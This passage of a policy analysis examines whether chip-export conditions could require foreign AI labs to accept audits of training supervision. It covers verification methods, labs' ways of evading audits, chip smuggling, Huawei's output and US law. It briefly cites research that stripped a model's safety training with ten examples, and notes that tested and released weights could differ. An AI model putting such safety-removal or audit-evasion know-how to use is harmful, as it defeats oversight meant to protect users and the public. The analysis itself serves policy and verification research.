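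The calculation assumes that repeating a faked segment always exposes it. But the same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the inspector has to allow some mismatch, and a dishonest lab might hide a change within it. Shavit called developing secure and efficient protocols "an important avenue for future work", and three years later the survey still puts them in the "requires R&D" group.

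Trade secrets are a more immediate obstacle. Anyone who repeats a segment of training needs a copy of the weights and the data, which is nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Cryptography can in theory prove that a computation was correct without revealing it, but Shavit found this far too slow for large models. He suggested using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Lab A might agree to one in Switzerland, but Lab B would have to keep its most valuable property in a building that its government doesn't control, and Beijing would have to approve.

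Another option is to use the isolated areas already built into chips such as the H100. Even the chip's owner can't see or change the work done there, so the chip can be used to prove that a particular program ran and produced a particular result. According to the survey, this still worked on only one chip at a time, which rules it out for a training run on thousands. It might be enough for part of an audit, though, because a small critic model fits on a single chip. Lab A could prove that the agreed critic had examined a given batch of answers.

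### What the records leave out

Suppose one entry in Lab A's records contains a 40-page engineering analysis written by the model, a list of possible flaws from a critic model, and a score of 0.8 from a human reviewer. An inspector who repeats that step can confirm that the critic produced roughly those objections and that the 0.8 went into training. But the inspector can't learn from this whether the reviewer spent an hour checking the objections or clicked a button after ten seconds, because the computation is the same either way.

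The condition for Labs A and B fails as written. It requires an honest audit, but honesty depends partly on what someone paid attention to, and a lab could keep flawless records of careless work.

An inspector can get some evidence of whether a lab's reviewers were careful by having other people redo a sample of their work. As a hypothetical example, if careful reviewers agree with each other on 80 percent of hard cases but with careless reviewers on only 60 percent, then in a random sample of 400 such cases, the inspector's reviewers would match about 320 answers from a lab with careful reviewers and about 240 from a lab with careless ones. That gap is far too large to be luck. Someone would have to measure the real agreement rates for each kind of task before using them against a lab.

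Re-scoring has a deeper problem, because scalable oversight is meant for work that people can't judge well. Answers that look right enough to fool Lab A's reviewers may also fool the inspector's, and the two groups would then agree despite the errors. The inspector could plant answers with known errors and see whether the lab's process finds them, but the lab might check those answers more carefully if it could recognize them.

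### Inspectors on site

Physical inspection needs no new technology, and the survey rates it as currently deployable. For a training condition, inspectors would learn more from talking to staff and reading the payroll than from counting chips, which is what people usually associate with inspection.

Lab A might claim that human reviewers scored two million answers. At ten minutes each, that would take about 333,000 hours, or around 185 people working full-time for a year. An inspector could check that these people exist by asking for their contracts, interviewing twenty of them separately and sitting beside a few while they work. This would catch a lab that had made up its audits altogether, but it would be much less useful against a lab that employed 185 real people and rushed them.

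The survey describes a scheme by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues say it is not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Ordinary audits rely more on the lab's cooperation. That may be acceptable for a company that wants to keep its supply of chips, but less so for one whose government is helping it cheat.

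Inspectors would also learn a lab's secrets. The evaluators Amodei wants inside American developers would at least not work for a rival state. Abroad, the seller could hire auditors from a third country, bar them from taking records off the site, and have them report only whether the lab met each term. These safeguards would protect the lab fairly well against copied files, but hardly at all against an experienced engineer who remembers what she saw.

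### Tests of the finished model

A finished model can carry traces of how its developer made it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the published weights of several Chinese models and reported strong signs that some of the best known, including Moonshot's K3 and DeepSeek's V4, had trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. As Fernholz points out, these signs don't show that the whole training run used those chips or that anyone broke the law, since the chips could have been in a data center outside China. The finding also comes from a single research effort. Still, an inspector might use such traces to catch a lab that lied about its hardware.

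There is no obvious equivalent for supervision. Two models could behave identically in every test even though reviewers scored one model's answers carefully and the other's carelessly, if the careless scoring happened to do no harm on the tested tasks. A test also applies only to the weights the inspector examined. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for under 20 cents. A lab could pass the test and then release a different model, unless someone compares the fingerprints of the tested and released weights.

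It is even harder to determine whether the audits made the model safer, because that depends on what the model would have been like without them. The direct test is to train the model twice, with and without the audits, and compare the results. At 10^26 operations, the second run would occupy Lab A's cluster for another 145 days. Researchers could make the comparison with much smaller models, though the result might not hold for large ones. A regulator would do better to treat whether audits improve safety as a research question, settle it as well as possible before choosing a method, and then ask each lab only whether it used that method.

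### Conditions an inspector could check

A seller could replace the original condition with several narrower duties that serve the same purpose, each with evidence that an outsider can obtain.

| Rewritten condition | How an inspector would check it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report any project that uses more than 14 million H100-hours, or the equivalent | Cloud billing records | A lab with its own chips has no independent bill |
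| Deposit fingerprints of the weights and scoring records every week during training | Note whether they arrive on time, and compare them with the full records later | The records may be an accurate account of careless work |
| Run an agreed critic model on answers that the auditor picks at random | Repeat a sample on a neutral cluster | The critic may miss the same flaws as the reviewers |
| Let the auditor's reviewers re-score a random sample, with a minimum rate of agreement | Compare the two sets of scores | Both groups may be fooled |
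| Release only weights that have passed the agreed tests | Compare fingerprints of the tested and released models | The model may behave differently outside the tests |

The weekly fingerprints are probably the best value. They cost almost nothing, reveal no trade secrets on their own and need no new hardware, because the lab's ordinary software can produce them. They also strengthen the other checks. If the auditor picks the sample only after the fingerprints arrive, the lab has to do all the work properly or risk the auditor checking a part it didn't.

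The critic model is the part of scalable oversight that an outsider can verify best, because it involves no human judgement. A seller that cares about verification therefore has a reason to prefer automated methods, even if methods that rely on human judges provide better supervision. This is a drawback, because it could push developers toward whatever is easiest to audit.

Lab A could meet all five conditions if it rented its chips and let auditors in. If it owned them, the seller would have to rely on site visits, power readings and Nvidia's software until chip meters are available. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a monitored alternative moves work to places where nobody can audit it. He is writing about published models, but his reasoning also applies to Lab A, because a lab that can rent good chips on acceptable terms has less reason to build a private cluster.

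Whether a condition on Lab B could be verified depends on where the work happens. If Lab B rents 20,000 H100s in Norway, the operator can count its chip-hours, collect the fingerprints and run the agreed critic on site. The human reviewers would probably be in China, where an auditor couldn't interview them or check the payroll without Beijing's permission. A seller that still wanted to deal with Lab B would have to drop the parts of the audit that depend on those reviewers, or require Lab B to employ them in Norway.

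## How far foreign developers depend on American chips, and whether conditions would drive them away

Lab A and Lab B will accept an auditor only if they can't get comparable compute elsewhere without one. The earlier example assumed that G, a lab's gain from American supply over its best alternative, was $1 billion. Evidence on who has which chips gives a rough but less arbitrary figure, and some idea of how fast G is changing.

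### The count of 100 in 103

Developers in China trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024, according to a December 2025 essay in AI Frontiers. The essay does not appear to be the original source of the figure, and it is unclear which dataset the 103 models come from.

Two counts with a clearer source support the same conclusion. Both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) used a narrower sample of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 and found that only two used Chinese chips.

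These counts give a small university model the same weight as a frontier one. They also depend on developers disclosing their hardware, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. Chinese laboratories have reason to keep quiet about using either smuggled Nvidia chips or Huawei chips that Washington says may be illegal to use, so it is hard to tell which way the missing models would move the result. The bigger problem is that the counts mostly describe models from 2024 and earlier, before the largest known training runs on Chinese chips.

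### American chips outside American control

A foreign developer can depend on American chips without giving the US government leverage over it. China has Nvidia chips that it bought legally, chips that smugglers brought in, and leases on chips in other countries, and the US government has something to withhold in only some of these cases.

Researchers usually count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined speed on paper. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of roughly 2 million, about 1.2 million of which came from legal imports and Chinese factories.

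Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Most of these come from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving imports by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch discounted some of the allegations and assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but the combined estimate has a wide 90 percent range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

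Other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, partly because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Fernholz attributed a much higher figure, about two million smuggled chips, to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's April 2026 report gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper bound of about 1.1 million, so the two million figure is either a later estimate or a mistake.

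Estimates of overseas rental are much less precise. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is hard to believe, since it would be more than half of the 16 million that the main American cloud companies hold. The lower bound equals about a third of the compute in China. ByteDance and Alibaba already rent large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers. The remote access rule of November 2026 gave Washington some control over this supply, which it had lacked when most of those leases began.

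Lab B's 20,000 H100s would be about 3 percent of the median estimate for smuggled compute. They might still be hard to assemble, because smugglers mostly sell in smaller batches. One of the largest single orders that Grunewald and Fist describe was for 2,400 H100s. But a lab with good connections could plausibly collect 20,000 in a year or two.

### Developers in the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere

Outside China, developers depend almost completely on American chips. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, its best-known model, in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The French company Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s. Britain's Graphcore sold its own training chips but struggled to find customers, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. Companies in Japan and South Korea also design AI chips, mostly for running finished models. TSMC or Samsung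 fabricates nearly all of these chips, so the most powerful would fall under American jurisdiction anyway.

These developers also start with much less compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, leaving Britain, Germany and Japan with marginal shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, found a similar split for late 2026, with 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so.

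A Gulf or European developer therefore has no alternative to American hardware, although it can often choose among several American sellers. Foreign governments have a little leverage in return. The Dutch government, for example, could cooperate less on controlling exports of ASML's machines if it disliked the terms offered to European laboratories.

### Chinese models trained on Chinese chips

The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, which the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK released in January 2024. iFLYTEK followed it a year later with a reasoning model, X1. Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Hugging Face found mentions of Ascend chips in the published training documents of only one notable laboratory, the Beijing developer Zhipu.

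The largest example is LongCat 2.0. The food-delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the training took about 10^25 operations, half as many as GPT-4 and a tenth of the audit threshold for Labs A and B. Meituan didn't name the chip, but Cunningham infers from its small memory that it was probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham also estimates that the final run could have taken about 33 days.

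Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, but nobody outside Meituan can confirm it. The company also hasn't disclosed how much time it lost to failures, and LongCat performs below the leading models. LongCat is good evidence that Chinese chips can complete a large run, but weak evidence that they can do so efficiently.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek released a preview of a later model, V4, in April 2026, Reuters reported that it had done some of the training on Ascend chips. But DePue analyzed the V4 weights and found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both could be right if DeepSeek used different chips for different stages of training.

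Reinforcement learning, the stage that an audit of reward signals is meant to cover, is also the stage a lab could most easily move to Chinese chips. Most of the work in it depends more on memory speed than on raw calculation, and Huawei's chips are relatively good at that kind of work. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 recent Nvidia ones. Cunningham thinks these chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and also handle much of the training after pre-training. Lab B could pre-train on rented H100s in Norway, copy the weights home and do the reinforcement learning on Huawei's Ascend chips, where no auditor would see it.

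A condition could forbid this by requiring Lab B to finish every stage on the licensed chips. The seller would then have to check what happened to the weights after they left.

### How much Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kessler of BIS, to Congress in June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
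| Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 | Huawei's reported target for the 910B and 910C |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Estimated production, including chips with foreign parts |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Estimated production |

Foreign parts probably explain most of the difference between estimates of what Chinese factories can produce and estimates of what Huawei assembled, since only the latter include them. Huawei used front companies to buy processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC. The analyst Lennart Heim thinks it obtained about three million in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs two dies, so that would be enough for around 1.5 million chips.

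Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are several times faster, so the gap in total performance is much wider. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Other Chinese companies add a little to Huawei's output. Cambricon, the largest of them in Cunningham's figures, shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025.

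The supply of high-bandwidth memory now limits Huawei's chip output. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips for the year are the 950PR model, which uses slower memory and suits only some kinds of work. Another 430,000 chips use old or smuggled memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would be around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's.

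Fabrication becomes the main limit later in the decade. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does. Huawei can make up for this with larger chips or several dies in one package, but larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2030, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

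Huawei's share of Nvidia's output matters more to the contest between the two countries than to whether a particular lab can avoid an audit. A million H100-equivalents a year is 1 percent of what Nvidia may sell in 2028, but it is enough for 50 clusters the size of Lab B's. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei already runs a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, four times what Lab B wants. Lab B would have to compete with every other Chinese company for chips, but if Beijing gave it priority, it could get enough for one run of 10^26 operations.

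### The Ascend warning and Huawei's sales abroad

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a milder statement about the risks of using the chips, but kept the same legal argument. American rules forbid anyone to buy, sell or use an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in making or supplying it. BIS presumes that Huawei designed the chips with American software, or had them made on American machines, without the necessary licences. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law.

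The warning makes Huawei's chips less attractive to a company that also wants American ones. If Lab A installs 5,000 Ascends, it risks losing access to Nvidia's chips, its American cloud accounts and perhaps its American bank. A company that Washington has already cut off has much less to lose. The warning therefore strengthens American leverage over Gulf developers but adds little over Chinese ones, although it may be one reason Meituan didn't name its supplier.

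Huawei has had few AI chips to sell abroad. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting them and probably wouldn't until it had met demand at home. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that her country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but withdrew the statement within about a day. Huawei's later bid for Egyptian government data centers suggests that it wants to sell abroad, but doesn't show that it has delivered any chips.

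Beijing could decide to export some chips for political reasons even while Chinese companies are short of them. A few thousand could run an existing Chinese model for a government's own offices, so Huawei competes more seriously for that kind of customer than for Lab A. To complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 145 days, Lab A would need about 70,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, the version with fast memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of those in 2026, and a Gulf company is unlikely to get the more than one-fifth share that Lab A would need.

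### What moves Beijing

Huang's warning that restrictions help Huawei is about refusing to sell chips. A condition on how buyers train AI would still allow sales, so the question is how much the condition itself would add to China's effort to replace American chips.

That effort began before the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 state plan listed hardware among the weaknesses that kept China from leading in AI. But the controls changed the policy. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes the emphasis on independence in AI as fairly recent. Official documents used to call for international cooperation, but by April 2025 Xi Jinping was urging a national effort to build AI hardware and software that no foreign country could cut off. Hugging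 Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also links the development of Chinese chips to tighter American controls. Neither source separates the effects of bans from those of conditions, and nearly everything they describe followed bans.

Beijing's decisions about purchases come closer to testing whether conditions would drive developers away. In the summer of 2025, it discouraged companies from buying the H20, although the only American condition was a payment from Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That chip needed no American licence, so its buyers had accepted no American terms. In November, Reuters reported that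 Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips, and those less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign ones. In 2026, Beijing held up most of the H200s.

If Beijing turned away chips that came with no conditions on the buyer, conditions can't have been the main reason, though they might have contributed. Chinese officials objected to tracking and remote shutdown in particular, and the Financial Times reported that they were also offended when Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A demand to let foreign auditors see how a laboratory trains its models would be more intrusive than anything Beijing had complained about, and could turn officials against purchases they would otherwise have allowed. No case so far shows a training condition, or any condition by itself, causing a Chinese company to switch.

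The stalled sales have helped Huawei. Its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and it expected $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Its memory suppliers have benefited too. Cunningham reports that shares in CXMT, China's largest memory chip maker, rose almost 500 percent on their first day of trading in 2026, and that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively.

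IFP, a Washington think tank, replies that American sales hardly affect Huawei's market, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing will create demand for whatever Huawei makes. IFP is probably right for the next two years. If Lab B refused an audit and ordered 70,000 Ascends at an assumed $20,000 each, Huawei would receive $1.4 billion, nearly 12 percent of its expected revenue for 2026. But Huawei would have sold those chips to someone else anyway, and the order wouldn't give it more memory to build new ones.

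Brookings has the stronger case over a longer period, because companies that expect steady sales can build factories. Software could help Huawei sooner. Nvidia's CUDA improved partly because leading laboratories kept finding its faults, and Huawei's equivalent is years behind. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei now that controls are pushing more work onto its chips. A condition that drove away even two or three of the best laboratories might therefore help Huawei more through their bug reports than through their purchases.

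### Satellites without American parts

Supporters of free exports often cite what happened to American satellites. In the 1990s two American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared the advice had also improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999, the State Department controlled commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A foreign satellite with even one controlled American part needed American permission for export and in practice could not be launched from China.

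The European manufacturer Alcatel Alenia Space, now Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering "ITAR-free" satellites that supposedly contained no parts covered by US arms export rules. China launched one of them, ChinaSat 6B, on its own rocket in 2007.

Estimates of how much market share American companies lost because of this differ. The Economist reported in 2008 that they had made 83 percent of commercial satellites before the change and that their share had since fallen to 50 percent. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers and wanted looser rules, said in 2012 that the share had dropped from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The two sets of figures probably don't cover the same market. The second also begins four years before the new rules, so some of that decline must have had other causes. European manufacturers were merging and becoming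 more competitive, and orders collapsed after the telecoms boom ended around 2001. Customers ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift market share by ten points or more.

The ITAR-free satellites turned out to contain some American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled components without the right licences, and Thales stopped offering the product line. By then Congress had let the president relax the rules, and in 2014 control over exports of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department, though the ban on exports to China remained.

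The episode shows that controls can create a market for products without American content, even among friendly buyers. But customers complained mainly of delays and uncertainty, so it is a better warning about slow, unpredictable licensing than about conditions themselves. Satellite buyers also had an advantage that Lab A lacks, because European companies could already build satellites about as good as American ones and only had to replace some components. Under the plant test, a chip designer who wanted to escape American jurisdiction would have to replace the machines in the factory, which only China is trying to do.

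### Cheaper training and free models

Gregory Allen testified to Congress that developers still need huge numbers of advanced chips, despite DeepSeek's efficient training of V3. Many commentators had taken that efficiency as proof that export controls had failed, and Allen accepted some of their criticism of the controls. A laboratory that learns to train twice as efficiently can train the same model with half the chips or use them all to train a better one, and frontier developers have mostly done the latter.

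Efficient training weakens leverage more when the condition applies only above a fixed amount of compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each piece of text. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. Western commentators describe K3 as a frontier-class model, yet it would be exempt from audits that start at 10^26 operations.

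Open models, whose weights anyone can download, reduce the value of access in another way. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that other developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the leading models. In a separate comparison of countries, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

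Suppose Lab A mainly wants a good Arabic-language model for its government. It could spend five months training one from scratch under audit, or it could download an open model that is four months behind the frontier and adapt it with a few hundred chips. The open model would sharply reduce V, the value of the 20,000 chips, for training. Lab A would still need many of the chips to serve its users, so the seller would keep some leverage. But the lab would be using American chips mostly to run a model trained under whatever supervision another developer chose. If Lab A instead wanted to lead, closing the four-month gap might be worth a great deal to it, and the open model would hardly change V.

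### How G changes for the two labs

A rough price for G comes from comparing what each lab would have to spend on chips for the same job, 10^26 operations in 145 days. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of K3 in about 49 days. Scaling that up,

50,000 × (49 × 100/24) ÷ 145 ≈ 70,000 chips.

On paper, 40,000 Ascend chips would match Lab B's 20,000 H100s, but large Ascend clusters lose more time to failures and communication. Cunningham's range for the K3 run is 33 to 146 days, so matching the H100s could take anywhere from 47,000 to 210,000 Ascend chips.

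| Chip | Number needed | Assumed price | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | About 8,000 | $40,000 | $0.3 billion |
| Nvidia H100 | 20,000 | $25,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Smuggled H100 | 20,000 | $37,500 to $50,000 | $0.75 billion to $1 billion |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 70,000 | $20,000 | $1.4 billion |

The B300 and 950DT prices come from Epoch AI. It also observes that resellers can charge one and a half to two times the original price, which is the basis for the price of smuggled chips. The totals leave out the cost of electricity, buildings and the engineers who would have to rewrite the software. Including these would make the Ascend option look worse.

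G depends on a lab's best alternative to legal chips, which for Lab B is probably smuggled Nvidia chips. These cost $250 million to $500 million more than legal ones. If Huawei were the only alternative, legal H100s would save Lab B about $900 million, close to the $1 billion in the earlier example. Even the low end of the smuggling range is above the $150 million assumed for audits, so Lab B might accept the terms if Beijing let it. It would refuse if its owners thought they would also lose a couple of hundred million dollars' worth of trade secrets through the audits, which seems plausible.

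Huawei has announced plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, reaching four times the 950's performance by late 2028. If it succeeds and the price per chip doubles over the same period, Lab B would need about 17,500 of the new chips, costing $700 million. Legal H100s at today's price would then save it only $200 million. Lab B's cost of using Huawei chips would have fallen by $700 million in about two years, slightly faster than the $300 million a year in the earlier example. H100s will also be cheaper by then, which would slow the decline in G.

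Lab B's ambitions could reverse that trend. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and a lab that wants to stay near the frontier needs more each year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. If Lab B were allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips with conditions attached, G for a frontier run would therefore rise for at least the next few years. Present policy doesn't let Lab B buy these chips at all, although they would give Washington the most leverage over it.

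Lab A can lawfully get B300s, and Huawei's chips would cost it about $1.1 billion more for the same run, if Huawei would deliver them at all. But Lab A can also rent unaudited American chips in France without an American licence, and as long as it can, its G is close to zero however far behind Huawei is. If Huawei were its only alternative, G would be several times the cost of the audits and should stay that way until Huawei has chips to spare, probably not before 2028. Applying the audit condition to every American chip and cloud provider would raise G to somewhere close to the full $1.1 billion.

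## Whether governments would use the leverage for safety

Washington could probably get Lab A to accept audits if it required every American chip and cloud provider to make them a condition of supply. But it would have to want the audits more than the other things it could ask for. So far it has asked for money, investment, security and distance from China. It also doesn't require such audits of American developers.

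### What American developers must do at home

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

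The closest thing to a national standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI), which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes each company's promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". Alignment here means roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends. An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board are supposed to check that the monitoring works.

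That promise comes closer to a training requirement than anything in the published chip licensing terms. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An American company could therefore skip its promised audits without breaking the law.

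State laws are binding but let developers decide how to manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute threshold, unlike the condition for Labs A and B. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law. Under the California and New York laws, a company could comply by publishing and following a fairly weak plan for supervising its training.

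The White House has opposed even duties of this kind. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers above the same 10^26 threshold to publish a safety plan and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The same administration therefore seems unlikely to demand audits of reward signals in Abu Dhabi.

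The EU's AI Act requires more. Companies, including American ones, that offer general-purpose models in Europe must document how they trained those models. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Act therefore probably imposes American developers' broadest legal duty to keep training records.

### A condition that binds only foreigners

If BIS made the audit a condition of Lab A's licence today, Lab A would pay $150 million for an audit its American competitors could skip. Its government could reasonably say that the condition protects American companies.

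Lab A might also doubt that the United States would carry out its threat. If American officials don't consider skipping an audit serious enough to forbid in California, they probably won't give up a billion dollars of chip sales over a skipped audit in the Gulf.

One-sided conditions can last, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required safeguards of states without nuclear weapons since 1970, while the five recognized nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. But those safeguards were meant to stop any other state from building a bomb, whereas a training condition would allow Lab A to do the same work as OpenAI. It is hard to explain why only the Abu Dhabi lab should need an auditor for that work.

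### A rule that binds both at once

Congress could avoid the double standard by passing one law that required audits of American developers and allowed chip exports only to countries or companies that accepted comparable audits. Neither side would then have to accept audits before the other did.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop construction of new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed national safeguards. It would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* says the export restrictions would cover China.

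The required safeguards go well beyond training. They include government review of AI products before release and protections covering workers, electricity prices and the environment. A country could supervise training very well and still fail to qualify because its electricity prices are too high. The bill has poor prospects. Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China".

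The United States has enforced a narrower reciprocal rule on shrimp. It required its own trawlers to fit their nets with devices that let sea turtles escape, and a 1989 law barred shrimp imports from countries without a comparable program. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted the law's aim but objected to how the United States applied it, partly because the United States insisted that other countries use essentially the same method. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that were equally effective, and the appeal body upheld the revised policy in 2001.

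That was a condition on how foreigners made a product, and it was easier to defend because American trawlers had the same duty. It applied to imports rather than exports, so it doesn't settle how trade law would apply to chips. It does suggest that Lab A should be able to propose its own method of oversight. An inspector would then have to judge whether two methods work equally well, which is much harder for reward signals than for fishing nets.

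Reciprocity could also make a domestic rule easier to pass. Suppose audits cost an American developer $150 million a year, and foreign rivals that skip them take another $400 million of its business. A purely domestic rule would then cost the developer $550 million. If an export clause also binds the rivals that would take three-quarters of that business, the cost falls to $250 million. Most of the remaining lost business would go to developers with their own chips, which in practice means Chinese developers.

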